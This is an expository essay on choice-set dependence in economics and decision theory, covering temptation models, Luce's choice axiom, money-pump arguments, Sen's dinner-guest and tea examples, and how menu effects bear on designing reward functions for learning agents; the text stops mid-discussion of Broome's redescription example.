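# Choice-set dependence in preferences and in the design of reward functions

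## What it means for an option's value to depend on the rejected options

In choice-set dependence, the value of an option changes with the other options available. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give the example of a salad, which is less attractive within sight and smell of a grilling steak than it is on its own. An agent with such preferences can wish it had never been offered the option it rejected. Economists, psychologists and marketing researchers have studied this pattern in people, and anyone who writes a scoring rule for an artificial agent also has to decide whether the score for what the agent did should depend on what it could have done instead.

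### Menus, choices and utilities

A menu, which economists also call a choice set, is the set of options an agent can choose from on one occasion. In *Preference for Commitment*, Dean (2017) imagines one restaurant that serves fish or a burger and another that serves a burger or a salad. A diner who books a table in the afternoon chooses between the menus {fish, burger} and {burger, salad}. In the evening, she chooses a dish from that restaurant's menu.

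A choice function c records only an agent's behaviour, where c(A) is the option the agent picks from menu A. If the diner orders fish at the first restaurant, then c({fish, burger}) = fish.

Theorists posit utility to explain behaviour. Classical utility assigns each option x a single number u(x), whatever else is on the menu, and the agent picks the available option with the highest number. Choice-set-dependent utility assigns a number u(x, A) to each option x on each menu A, so a salad can be worth 6 on one menu and 4 on another. The agent still picks the option with the highest number on the current menu. Classical utility is the special case in which u(x, A) is the same for every menu A that contains x.

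In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) separate two assumptions that the classical picture combines. The first, rationality, is that the agent picks from any menu the option that makes it happiest given that menu. The second, which they call menu independence of welfare, is that an option gives the same satisfaction whichever menu it came from. An agent can be rational in this sense and still violate menu independence, so choice-set dependence is not by itself a failure to maximise.

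### Three effects of a longer menu

Adding an option to a menu can change what an agent chooses by giving it something better to pick. Suppose a diner eats vegetables when the kitchen has nothing else and fatty food when it has both. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that this is unsurprising. A utility of 3 for vegetables and 5 for fatty food on every menu explains both choices, so they are not evidence that the value of either option depends on the choice set.

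A diner who picks salad from {salad, soup} but soup from {salad, soup, steak} has made a reversal. No classical utility function can produce both choices, because the first requires u(salad) > u(soup) and the second requires the opposite. Kőszegi and Rabin give the general rule. If an agent maximises its satisfaction, and that satisfaction doesn't depend on the menu, then it picks the same option from any two menus that both contain both of its picks (ties aside). A reversal therefore shows that the agent isn't maximising or that its satisfaction depends on the menu. Researchers look for reversals by studying decoys, which are options that few people choose but that shift the choice between the others.

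The third possibility is that the rejected options affect satisfaction but not the choice. A diner orders the salad whether or not the restaurant also serves steak, but enjoys it less when steak is on the menu. A classical diner could have the same choice function, yet would have no reason to avoid restaurants that serve steak. Samuelson and Swinkels note that someone who is certain to stick to a diet may still make an effort to avoid rich food. A classical agent would be wasting that effort, because removing an option she would refuse anyway does not change her satisfaction.

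Real cases often mix these effects, and then behaviour is easy to misread. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who picks candy from {candy, apple} but would be better off with the apple as her only option:

u(apple, {apple}) > u(candy, {candy, apple}) > u(apple, {candy, apple}).

Samuelson and Swinkels describe a person with a bowl of cashews before dinner. Her first choice is to have no cashews in sight, her second is to eat them, and her last is to look at them without eating. Someone who watches only what she takes will see an ordinary preference for eating cashews over not eating them. Her preference for having none in sight shows when she asks somebody to put the bowl away.

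### Why choices from a menu do not show what the menu is worth

A change in satisfaction alone leaves no trace in the choice function, and the reason takes one line of algebra. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, take a utility u(x, A) and add to it any function W of the menu:

ũ(x, A) = u(x, A) + W(A).

When the agent compares two options on menu A, W(A) appears on both sides and cancels, so the two utilities predict the same choice from every menu. The diner would order the same dish whether W were minus 100 or plus 100 for every menu with a steak on it.

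Kőszegi and Rabin conclude from this that, for any record of choices, however rich, and any menu Z in it, some utility function fits every choice and also makes Z the best menu the agent could face. Starting from any bounded utility function that fits the record, adding a large enough constant to the utility of every option when the menu is Z produces such a function. Their extreme illustration is a person who always picks cake over a painful early death but would be happiest if death were the only option. Common sense about what makes people happy rules her out, but no amount of data on her choices could.

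Choices between menus carry more information. The standard model is that of Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*. In the morning, before she is hungry, a diner prefers a vegetarian dish x to a hamburger y. At lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. If she can resist it at some cost to herself, her morning ranking of the possible lunch menus is

{x} over {x, y}, and {x, y} over {y}.

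She eats the vegetarian dish whether the menu is {x} or {x, y}, so the food cannot explain why she prefers the shorter menu. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that, in their model, whenever an agent exercises self-control, there is a smaller menu that she strictly prefers and from which she would choose the same thing. Giving something up to face a smaller menu later is called commitment. A classical agent never does this, because for her a menu is exactly as good as its best option.

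Even this evidence assumes that the diner has no feelings about the morning decision, which is itself a choice from a menu of menus. She may have them. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone who would be happier with no candy in reach but who feels like a weakling whenever she removes it herself. She never commits, so she behaves like a person who likes candy and suffers no temptation. Bernheim and colleagues discuss another of Kőszegi and Rabin's cases, in which a woman called Norma has to divide a sum of money with a friend. Norma splits it equally because she would feel responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. She fervently wishes that someone else would take over and give her everything, but she would decline to hand the decision to such a person, because handing it over would also be her doing. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, had already allowed for preferences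 that depend on the process of choice and on who does the choosing.

Bernheim and colleagues prove that even data on choices from menus, from menus of menus, and so on up to any fixed level cannot determine how much the agent values simply receiving an option. Assuming that the agent is indifferent to the menu at the highest level would determine this value, but one cannot test that assumption with data up to that level.

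How much this matters depends on the case. Someone who books a vegetarian restaurant probably does not agonise over the booking, so her willingness to pay for it is decent evidence of how much worse off she would have been with a hamburger on the menu. Norma's choices between menus are close to useless as evidence. Bernheim and colleagues instead ran an online experiment in which they asked people about the guilt, pride, financial satisfaction and other feelings that went with each way of dividing a small sum. They estimated from the participants' choices how much weight those feelings carried, and used the weights to value divisions that a computer had imposed. Participants were better off with a given division when the computer picked it, without revealing the alternative, than when they picked it themselves. Awareness of a more lucrative alternative was enough to lower their well-being.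 The method relies on people's reports of how they feel and expect to feel, but it can measure effects that cannot be inferred from choices alone.

### The difference part and the level part

The term W(A), which cancels within a menu, suggests a way to divide up what a menu does. Choose a classical utility u(x) as a baseline and write

u(x, A) = u(x) + d(x, A) + L(A).

The level part, L(A), shifts every option on the menu A by the same amount. The difference part, d(x, A), changes the gaps between the options. To make the split unique, let L(A) be the average shift over the options in A, so that the difference part averages to zero. The agent's choice from A then depends only on the baseline and the difference part, while the menu's value to the agent also depends on the level part.

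Gul and Pesendorfer's model gives a clean case. Let g(x) be the value of x when it is the only option, and let t(x) measure how tempting x is. The value of a menu A is then

max over x in A of [g(x) + t(x)], minus max over y in A of t(y).

The agent picks the option with the highest g + t, and an amount set by the most tempting option on the menu is then subtracted from that value. This amount is the same whichever option she picks, so subtracting it lowers every option's value equally and leaves the ranking by the baseline g + t unchanged.

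Suppose a bistro serves a plain salad with g = 6 and a soup with g = 4, neither of them tempting (t = 0). A steakhouse serves a better salad with g = 7 and t = 0, and a steak with g = 3 and t = 2.

| Menu | Option | Baseline (g + t) | Level part | Value on this menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bistro | Plain salad | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Bistro | Soup | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Steakhouse | Better salad | 7 | −2 | 5 |
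| Steakhouse | Steak | 5 | −2 | 3 |

The diner orders salad in both places, with or without the level part. If only the baseline counted, she would go to the steakhouse, where the salad is worth 7, rather than the bistro, where it is worth 6. With the level part included, she goes to the bistro because its salad, though worse, leaves her better off by 1, and she would pay up to that amount to eat there.

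A difference part appears in a variant that Gul and Pesendorfer also describe, in which some choices leave the agent more susceptible to temptation than others. Picking x from A is worth g(x) + s(x)[t(x) − max t], where s(x) is the susceptibility associated with x and max t is the highest temptation in A. Let salad have g = 10, t = 1 and s = 2, and let soup have g = 8, t = 1 and s = 1. From {salad, soup} the diner picks salad, which is worth 10 against soup's 8. Now add a steak with g = 1, t = 5 and s = 1. Salad falls to 2, soup falls to 4, the steak is worth 1, and the diner orders soup. The average shift from g over the three dishes is −4, which is the level part. The choice reverses because salad loses 4 more than the average.

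The split depends on the baseline. Measured against g alone, the steakhouse would also have a difference part, because the steak gives back the 2 units that its temptation takes away. It is safer to check whether the gap between two options is the same on two menus that include both, because the answer does not depend on the baseline.

A level part need not be negative, either. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that a rejected option can only hurt, but Bernheim and colleagues see good reason to think that people care about autonomy, and for someone who does, a longer menu could raise the value of everything on it. The two parts can also come from one source. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a single number z is the utility of forgoing an option in plain view, and the utility is classical when z = 0. When z is negative, it both widens the gap between taking and refusing the option and makes refusing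 worse than it would have been with the option out of sight.

### Reward functions and the people who write them

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by scoring its actions. The reward function assigns the scores, and the policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. The actions available at a given moment form a menu, the policy corresponds to the choice function, and the reward function corresponds to utility. A designer can write a classical reward function, which gives an action the same score regardless of which other actions were available, or one whose scores depend on the actions the agent rejected.

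The level part matters when the agent acts more than once, because an early action can determine which menu it faces later. Suppose a robot loses 2 points on entering any room that contains a certain tool, whether or not it uses the tool. Once inside, the robot has no new reason to prefer one task to another, but beforehand it has a reason to take a route that avoids the room.

The designer's objective is what the maker of an agent wants to achieve. The agent's reward is the signal or utility that the agent maximises, and it may differ from the objective by accident or on purpose. Samuelson and Swinkels apply this distinction to animals by treating natural selection as if it were a designer. The objective is for the agent to survive long enough to reproduce, yet the agent gets utility from eating. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, explains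 this gap as a way to combine two kinds of knowledge. A long evolutionary history has established that food is advantageous, while the individual knows where the food is, and a built-in taste for food lets the agent use both. An uneaten steak contributes nothing to the designer's objective, but it could still belong in the agent's reward if including it led to better decisions.

Rejected options can affect the agent's utility in two ways. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, distinguish the utility on which people base a choice from the utility they experience afterwards, which psychologists report is routinely lower. If a menu changes what the diner orders, it has changed her decision utility. If she orders the same salad but enjoys it less, the menu has changed her experienced utility, which she may or may not have foreseen when she chose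 the restaurant.

Theorists disagree about whether choice-set dependence is a fault. Some think it is, because a rejected option gives the agent nothing and so should not affect the value of the others. Others argue that the dependence disappears once the options are fully described, because a salad chosen when steak is available is a different option from a salad that is the only dish on offer. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the dependence as a useful correction for agents with poor information, while other researchers derive it from the agent's limited capacity to represent values. The dispute is partly about what counts as one option and partly about whether an agent would choose better if its reward were the designer's objective. If it would not, there is a further question of whether the agent lacks knowledge or capacity.

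## The view that an option's value should not depend on the menu

One argument for this view is that a rejected option gives a person nothing, so a steak that a diner turns down should not affect the value of her salad. This will not persuade anyone who has found it hard to ignore a tempting option. Economists can also cite a theorem that anyone who chooses consistently behaves as if she had a classical utility function, and some philosophers add that anyone who chooses inconsistently can end up paying for things she could have had for free.

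### Two consistency conditions and the ranking behind them

Suppose a diner picks soup from {salad, soup, steak}, and the kitchen then runs out of steak. If her choices satisfy contraction consistency, which Sen called property alpha, she still picks soup. She had already turned the steak down, so losing it gives her no reason to change her mind. In general, an agent who picks x from a menu also picks x from any shorter version of that menu that still includes x.

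A second condition deals with ties. Let C(A) be the set of all options the agent would be willing to pick from menu A. Expansion consistency, or property beta, holds if, whenever x and y are both in C(A), every longer menu B that includes A has either both or neither in C(B). A diner violates it if she would be willing to take either salad or soup at the bistro, but at the steakhouse would be willing to take the salad and not the soup.

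Together the two conditions are equivalent to having a ranking. Gray states this result in the lecture slides *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference*, for someone who could observe an agent's choice in every possible situation. The agent's choices from all the finite menus that can be formed from a set of options satisfy alpha and beta if and only if a single ranking exists by which the agent always picks the highest-ranked options available. The ranking is complete, so it covers every pair of options, and transitive, so if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.

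The proof is short if the agent picks exactly one option from each menu. There are then no ties for beta to apply to, so alpha is enough.

1. Say that x ranks above y if the agent picks x from {x, y}. She picks something from every pair, so the ranking is complete.
2. Suppose x ranks above y, and y above z. What does she pick from {x, y, z}? If she picked y, alpha would require her to pick y from {x, y}, but she picks x. If she picked z, alpha would require her to pick z from {y, z}, but she picks y. So she picks x, and by alpha she also picks x from {x, z}. The ranking is therefore transitive.
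3. Take any menu A and call her pick x. By alpha, she also picks x from every pair made up of x and another member of A. So x is the highest-ranked option on A.

For a finite set of options, counting how many others each option beats gives a classical utility.

This standard is demanding. Only 6 of the 24 possible choice functions over three dishes come from a ranking, and only 24 of the 20,736 over four dishes do. The standard is also useful for prediction. With ten dishes, a classical diner's choices from the 45 pairs determine what she will order from all 1,013 menus of two or more dishes.

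In *A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem*, Junnan He (2012) objects that many of the classic results depend on seeing people choose from menus of two or three options, and that such complete data are not available in practice. His theorem shows that many of the standard conditions are still equivalent without those small menus, provided that the collection of menus has certain other properties.

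A more important limit is that alpha and beta constrain only choices. The level part of a menu's effect never changes a choice, so the theorem gives no reason to object to it. Anyone who objects to the level part has to argue instead that having more options should never make an agent worse off.

### Luce's axiom and the two buses

People do not always choose the same thing from the same menu. The psychologist Duncan Luce therefore proposed a consistency condition for probabilities, in work he published in 1957 and 1959. Write p(a, A) for the probability that the agent chooses a from menu A, and p(B, A) for the probability that her choice from A falls somewhere in a smaller set B. Luce's choice axiom is that, for every a in B,

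p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A).

Suppose a diner orders salad or soup half the time when the menu is {salad, soup, steak}, and orders salad 60% of the time when the menu is {salad, soup}. By the axiom, she orders salad from the full menu 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) follows in one step. Write the axiom for a and again for b, where both are in B, and divide one equation by the other. The factor p(B, A) cancels, which leaves

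p(a, A) / p(b, A) = p(a, B) / p(b, B).

The odds of a over b are therefore the same on the long menu as on the short one. In the example, the odds of salad over soup are 60 to 40 without the steak and 30 to 20 with it. Luce also proved that if every option has some chance of being picked over every other, then each option has a fixed positive weight, and its probability on any menu is its weight divided by the sum of the weights on that menu. These weights are very close to a classical utility.

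Luce later called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) make this precise in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*. They prove that an agent satisfies the axiom exactly when two conditions hold: the options she sometimes picks from a menu are the top ones in a single ranking, as under alpha and beta, and she breaks ties among them by the ordinary rule for conditional probability.

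Luce's axiom nevertheless fails for some sensible choosers. Debreu gave the best-known example in 1960, and Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) retell it with a train and two buses that differ only in colour. A commuter picks each option half the time from any pair. By IIA, the odds between any two must still be even when all three are available, so she must pick each a third of the time. But if she doesn't care about the colour of the bus, adding the second bus should still leave her taking the train half the time.

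| Menu | Train | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and blue bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | not offered |
| All three, if IIA holds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three, if colour doesn't matter | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Blavatskyy (2023) describes the same pattern with a car instead of the train, where adding the red bus halves the blue bus's share and leaves the car's share unchanged. A bus company that forecast demand with Luce's rule would expect to gain a third of the train's passengers by painting half its buses red.

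The commuter's values don't depend on the menu. Suppose each morning she wakes with one of four rankings, all equally likely: train, red, blue; train, blue, red; red, blue, train; or blue, red, train. She takes the highest-ranked option available, so her choice satisfies alpha every day. Her choices over many mornings still produce the bottom row of the table. A violation of IIA is therefore poor evidence of choice-set dependence, because similar options produce one even when no option's value depends on the menu.

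Alpha does imply a weaker condition on her probabilities. On any morning when she would take the train from the longer menu, she would also take it from the shorter one, so adding an option can never raise the probability that she chooses one that was already there. A decoy that raises another option's probability is much harder to reconcile with classical utility than the red bus is.

### The money pump

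The traditional argument for alpha is that an agent who violates it can lose money. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a professor who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. A dean charges her $20 for each swap to a contract she prefers. After three swaps she is back with her original contract and has lost $60. She violates alpha because her preferences between pairs form a cycle, so whichever contract she would choose from all three, she would reject it when choosing between it and one of the others.

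An agent whose preference between two options reverses when a third appears has a similar problem. The diner in the susceptibility example above values salad at 10 and soup at 8 when steak is unavailable, but salad at 2 and soup at 4 when it is available. She holds a salad and values a dollar at one unit, and a trader who controls whether steak is available charges her $1 each time she swaps one dish for the other.

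| What the trader does | Value of keeping her dish | Value of swapping, after the fee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings out a steak | 2 (salad) | 4 − 1 = 3 (soup) | She has soup and is $1 poorer |
| Takes the steak away | 8 (soup) | 10 − 1 = 9 (salad) | She has salad and is $2 poorer |

She now has the salad she started with, and the trader has $2. He can bring the steak back and start again, and ten rounds would cost her $20. This works as long as she will pay a little to satisfy each of her preferences.

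She can stop this by thinking ahead. If she knows that the steak will be gone before she eats, she can see that if she takes the soup, she will later pay to swap it back for the salad. Her choice at the first step is therefore between salad for free and salad for $2, so she refuses to trade. Gustafsson accepts this reply to the standard pump. He also accepts that losing money to a trader who hides his plan need not be irrational, because the trader knows more than she does. The simple pump therefore threatens only an agent who treats each offer as the last.

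Foresight does not help if the trader asks for the money first. Gustafsson builds such a pump for circular preferences, and a version of it works on the diner. The trader offers to leave for $1, in which case she eats her salad with only soup as the alternative. If she refuses, he will bring out the steak and let her eat any of the three dishes for free. She foresees that with the steak there she will take the soup, so she is choosing between salad for $1 and free soup. Because she prefers salad to soup by more than $1 when those are the only two dishes, she pays, even though she could have refused and eaten her salad for free.

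A defender of the diner will answer that the salad she paid for differs from the free one because she was paying for the steak's absence. With the steak available, the salad was worth 2 to her, and she would have eaten the soup, which was worth 4. By paying she gets 9, and she would have been willing to pay up to $6.

Gustafsson responds that this kind of redescription needs limits, because if any difference in circumstances can make two outcomes distinct, no series of choices is ever inconsistent. He treats two outcomes as the same exactly when a rational agent must be indifferent between them. That seems right, but it means the money pump can't show whether it is rational to care about a steak one isn't going to eat. If it is rational, the diner has lost nothing, and if it isn't, she was irrational before the trader arrived.

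The argument is much stronger against a different diner, who gets 10 from salad and 8 from soup whatever else is on the table, but who reliably takes the soup whenever there is a steak. She also pays the trader, because 9 is better than 8, but she could have kept her salad for free. Paying makes sense given what she would do next, so the fault is in her pattern of choice. Money pumps therefore count against letting the menu change an agent's choices when it doesn't change how much each option satisfies her, but they count for little when it does.

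She might also try to escape by resolving at the outset to keep her salad whatever the trader brings out. Gustafsson considers six accounts of how such a resolution could work and rejects them all. If she still wants the soup when she has to choose, keeping the salad means acting against her own preference. If the resolution changes what she wants, she has escaped by giving up the preferences being tested.

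Avoiding money pumps doesn't require a classical utility either. In *On Money Pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) show that behaviour can be invulnerable to them while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions, and that deriving a single ranking requires further conditions. Gustafsson doesn't claim that traders who run money pumps are common. He holds that whether preferences are rational can't depend on the luck of never meeting one. Since a weakness that nobody exploits does no harm, someone who builds an agent for a particular job may reasonably care more about how likely it is to meet such a trader.

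### Whether more options can make an agent worse off

Classical agents have a further advantage, and this one does bear on the level part. If a menu is worth as much as the best option on it, then adding an option can raise its value or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it:

if A is part of B, then max over x in B of u(x) ≥ max over x in A of u(x).

In the blog post *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes the intuition that if you are going to choose X and someone offers you a Y that you know is worse, you can still choose X.

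The claim needs several conditions. Yudkowsky points out that considering options takes effort, and that a chess program would be trivial to write if the winning move were the only legal one. The agent also has to know what the options are. A reader commenting on *Harmful Options* objected that a blind choice between a lady and a tiger is better than one between a lady and two tigers. The second tiger does lower the chance of finding the lady from 1/2 to 1/3, but only because the chooser doesn't know which door is new. If she knew, she could ignore it and keep her original odds. Another reader noted that a prankster can harm even an ideal reasoner by adding an option that looks better than it is.

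The main exceptions arise when other people respond to what the agent is able to do. In a typical example from game theory, a general holds a town with a bridge behind him, and an enemy is deciding whether to attack. Keeping the town in peace is worth 2 to the general, retreating is worth 0 and fighting is worth −1. The enemy gets 2 if he attacks and the general retreats, −1 if they fight, and 0 if he stays home. While the bridge stands, the general would retreat rather than fight, so the enemy attacks and the general gets 0. If the general burns the bridge, he would have to fight, so the enemy stays home and the general gets 2. Losing an option makes the general better off by 2, even though both sides are rational.

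People sometimes respond to what a choice reveals. Another commenter observed that some couples would like a prenuptial agreement but would rather the law required one, because asking for one may anger the other partner.

In Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky also mentions, a reliable predictor responds to the agent's expected choice before the agent makes it. The predictor puts a large sum in box B only if it expects the agent not to take box A, which holds a small sum. An agent who takes both boxes whenever it can would do better if it could take only box B. Yudkowsky thinks an ideally rational agent would never regret being offered box A as well, and that such regret is a sign of a faulty way of making decisions.

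None of these cases involves choice-set dependence. The general values peace at 2 and retreat at 0 whether or not the bridge is standing, and burning it changes only what the enemy does. The diner at the steakhouse is different. Her salad is worth 5 instead of 7 because there is a steak on the menu, even though she knows what all the dishes are, nobody is reacting to her, and ordering takes almost no effort. Someone who holds the classical view has to say either that she is making a mistake or that the steak affects her in a way that the word "salad" doesn't capture.

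## The view that the dependence disappears once options are fully described

On this view, preferences appear to depend on the choice set only because someone has described the options too briefly, and a longer description can supply what is missing. If "salad with no steak on the menu" and "salad with a steak on the menu" count as two options, with values of 7 and 5 respectively, the diner at the steakhouse has a classical utility.

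### The last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as her objectives, values or norms. Suppose we know only this about a chooser:

c({x, y}) = x and c({x, y, z}) = y.

The chooser violates contraction consistency because she picks y from the longer menu but rejects it on the shorter one. Sen then describes the situation behind these choices, in an example that Bossert and Suzumura quote at length in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008). The chooser is a guest at a dinner table, x is taking nothing, and y and z are apples. She takes an apple when the basket holds two, but not when it holds only one, because taking the last apple would be rude.

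Good manners can also produce a cycle. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) recounts another of Sen's cases, in which a friend offers you two desserts and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but you politely take the small apple over the big one. Your choices are cyclic, like those of the professor who paid the dean for each new contract, but nothing is obviously wrong with yours.

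Sen later added that people sometimes have to choose before they have made up their minds. A diner who hasn't yet ranked salad against soup when the waiter arrives may order one tonight and the other tomorrow. Neither order shows that she values that dish more, so the switch doesn't show that her values have changed.

### When the menu carries information

In Sen's second example, a distant acquaintance invites you to tea. You would rather go than stay at home, but when he mentions that you could also have some cocaine, you stay at home. The offer has changed your opinion of the acquaintance and his house, even though you never wanted the cocaine. Sen calls this the epistemic value of the menu.

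Bossert and Suzumura explain the reversal by separating what you pick from what then happens to you. Picking tea can lead to tea in a house where people take cocaine or in one where they don't. Suppose the first is worth 2 to you, the second 10, and staying at home 6. If you think 5% of your acquaintances keep cocaine, accepting the first invitation is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6, so you go. After the second invitation you know that people in the house take cocaine, so tea is worth 2 and you stay at home. The three outcomes have the same values in both cases.

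Luce and Raiffa gave an earlier example in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant passes over the steak, then switches to it on learning that the kitchen also serves frog's legs, which he doesn't want. Suppose a steak is worth 10 to him from a good kitchen and 0 from a bad one, while a safer dish is worth 6 from either. Half of all kitchens are good, and frog's legs are on the menu at 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule,

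P(good | frog's legs) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

With frog's legs on the menu, the steak is worth about 8.9 and the diner orders it. Without them, the chance of a good kitchen is about 0.18, the steak is worth 1.8, and he orders the safer dish. Hudík's *When x Becomes x′* describes a case where the same inference has the opposite effect, in which a patient leaves her physician after learning that he also offers homeopathy.

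If the menu affects choice only by conveying information, the effect should vanish once the chooser already has that information. A diner who has heard from a reliable friend that the kitchen is excellent will order the steak whether or not frog's legs are on the menu. The dinner guest is different because she leaves the last apple even though she already knows it is a nice one.

### What people infer about whoever made the menu

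Someone has usually selected the options on a menu, and a chooser can wonder why they picked those. *Social inferences from choice context*, by Bogard, Reiff and colleagues, reports seven experiments with 3,328 participants on what happens when a seller includes a dominated option, which is worse than some other option in at least one respect and better in none.

In the first experiment, 402 people imagined buying binoculars from an unfamiliar vendor on Amazon. Some saw two pairs, and others saw the same two plus a third that cost more than one of them and magnified less. Of those who saw the third pair, 83.0% said they would keep looking at other vendors, compared with 74.5% of those who didn't. They also distrusted the vendor more, with an average rating of 4.57 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.41. This is a level effect, since the third pair made everything the vendor sold less attractive.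 There was also a difference effect, since the share of people preferring the pair that was clearly better than the third rose from 72% to 84%.

The change in the share who kept looking is modest, and the binoculars purchase was hypothetical. In another experiment, 149 participants received offers of work from two real people. One offered two minutes for 10 cents or five minutes for 25 cents. The other made the same two offers and added a third, six minutes for 20 cents. Participants then chose one of them as a partner in a game where they could hand over money and hope to get some back. Only 28.9% chose the person who had added the worse offer. Bogard and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have wanted to punish that person, in which case their choices reflected more than an inference.

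People also preferred the shorter menu when they chose between sellers. In a hypothetical choice, two investment companies offered the same two plans, and one also offered a third that was worse than either. Only 26.1% of 490 participants chose the company with three plans. If a menu were worth exactly as much as its best option, they would have had no reason to avoid the longer menu.

Another experiment varied the apparent reason for the bad option. Its 797 participants read a flyer from an internet provider and rated their trust in the company from −7 to +7.

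| Third plan on the flyer | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 1.09 |
| Slower and more expensive than another plan | −1.49 |
| The same, but only because the better plan was on special offer | 1.04 |
| Very slightly faster than another plan and much more expensive | 0.24 |

In the second and third rows, participants could buy the same plans at the same prices. An innocent explanation for the bad plan removed the distrust, so the plan's presence alone did not cause it. The number of plans did not cause it either, because in an earlier experiment with the same fictional company, adding a third plan that was faster and more expensive than the other two barely changed distrust.

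Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021), in *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, compared two menus that differed only in how one option came to be included. In their second experiment, 97 people chose a newspaper subscription. A control group saw two offers, online access for $99 and online and print together for $125. A second group could also buy print alone for $125. A third group saw the same three offers but learned that the print-only offer was on the website by mistake, although they could still buy it.

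Every group saw the same two offers, one of which was a joint subscription. Among people who chose one of these two, 18 of 30 took the joint subscription when the print-only offer was deliberate, compared with 8 of 31 when it was a mistake and 11 of 33 in the control group. People who saw the deliberate offer also rated print access as more important to them. They may have reasoned that a publisher who sells print at that price must think print is worth having.

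The groups were small, and an earlier version with online access at $59 gave a weaker result. That version also has a reporting problem, because the choices listed for the mistaken-offer group outnumber its members. Participants may also have ignored an offer they knew was a mistake. Even so, the second experiment is hard to explain if a rejected option affects people only through its price and quality, which were the same in both groups.

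### When taking the apple is the problem

A classical agent with sensible beliefs about sellers could behave like most of the people in these experiments. The dinner guest is harder to explain this way, because she isn't learning anything. She minds taking the last apple herself, but could eat it with a clear conscience if the host put it on her plate.

Bossert and Suzumura rank an apple above nothing for the guest. They record the norm separately, as a list of forbidden pairs, each with a menu and an option that one may not pick from it. The guest's list has one entry, which forbids picking the apple from the menu {nothing, apple}. She picks the highest-ranked option that the norm permits, so the same ranking explains why she takes nothing from the short menu and an apple from the long one.

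They also prove the condition under which some preference relation, not necessarily a transitive one, can explain a person's choices given such a list. Her choices reveal x to be at least as good as y if she picks x from some menu on which the norm permits y. The condition is that she is willing to pick a permitted option from a menu whenever her choices reveal it to be at least as good as every permitted option on that menu. If the list is empty, this is the ordinary theory of choice without norms.

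Hudík instead puts the norm into the description of the apple. The last apple has a low score for social appropriateness, and the guest cares about that score. The two approaches give different predictions for a hungry guest. Suppose an apple is normally worth 3 to her and the rudeness of taking the last one subtracts 5. She leaves it. If she is hungry enough for the apple to be worth 8, she takes it, because 8 − 5 is more than 0. If the norm were a prohibition, she would leave it however hungry she was.

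### Writing the menu into the outcome

Hudík has a good reply to the worry that redescribing an option as "taking the last apple" can seem like a trick to rescue a theory. No two options are ever identical, because they differ at least in when and where they are available. Anyone who says that a diner ordered the same soup on Monday and Tuesday is already assuming that the day doesn't matter.

In Hudík's model, an option is a list of the features the chooser perceives, and each feature is multiplied by 1 if she attends to it and by 0 if she doesn't. Two options are the same for her when their lists match after this multiplication. An observer who attends to different features may therefore find her choices inconsistent when she doesn't.

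The problem, as Gustafsson warned, is that this works for any behaviour. If we replace each option x with the pair (x, A), meaning "x, chosen from menu A", no pair appears on two menus, so no choice can violate contraction consistency. We can then assign 1 to the pair the agent picks from each menu and 0 to the others. This gives a classical utility function over the pairs, and we can construct one this way for every possible choice function. With three dishes, rankings of the dishes produce only 6 of the 24 possible choice functions, while rankings of the pairs produce all 24.

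The philosopher John Broome calls this the emptiness problem. Lists of forbidden pairs have the same problem, because one can always forbid everything that the agent didn't pick. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list, though they don't suggest that every list is desirable as a set of norms. Their theory is therefore hard to test unless one knows the norm before looking at the choices.

Redescription also introduces comparisons that nobody can make by choosing from a single menu. The guest can't choose between "the last apple" and "one of two apples", because the basket can't hold one apple and two apples at once. She could choose between two dinner parties, which would be some evidence, but she may have feelings about making that choice too.

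One way to give a redescription content is to require it to fit more than the case that prompted it. Dietrich and List (2015), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, model a person who considers only certain properties of the options and picks the option whose properties she likes best. These may include properties that an option has only in its context, such as being the last one in the basket. Other options can have the same property, so if it explains why the guest leaves the last apple, she should also leave the last pear and the last slice of cake. If she takes both, "last one in the basket" was the wrong description.

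### Broome's limit

This test excludes ad hoc explanations, but someone could be perfectly regular in caring about a property that gives her no reason to care. Broome's proposal would exclude that too. His example, as Mamou presents it, is a man called Maurice who chooses home over a trip to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if the alternative was a mountain. His preferences become consistent once we distinguish home-instead-of-Rome from home-instead-of-mountaineering:

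home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

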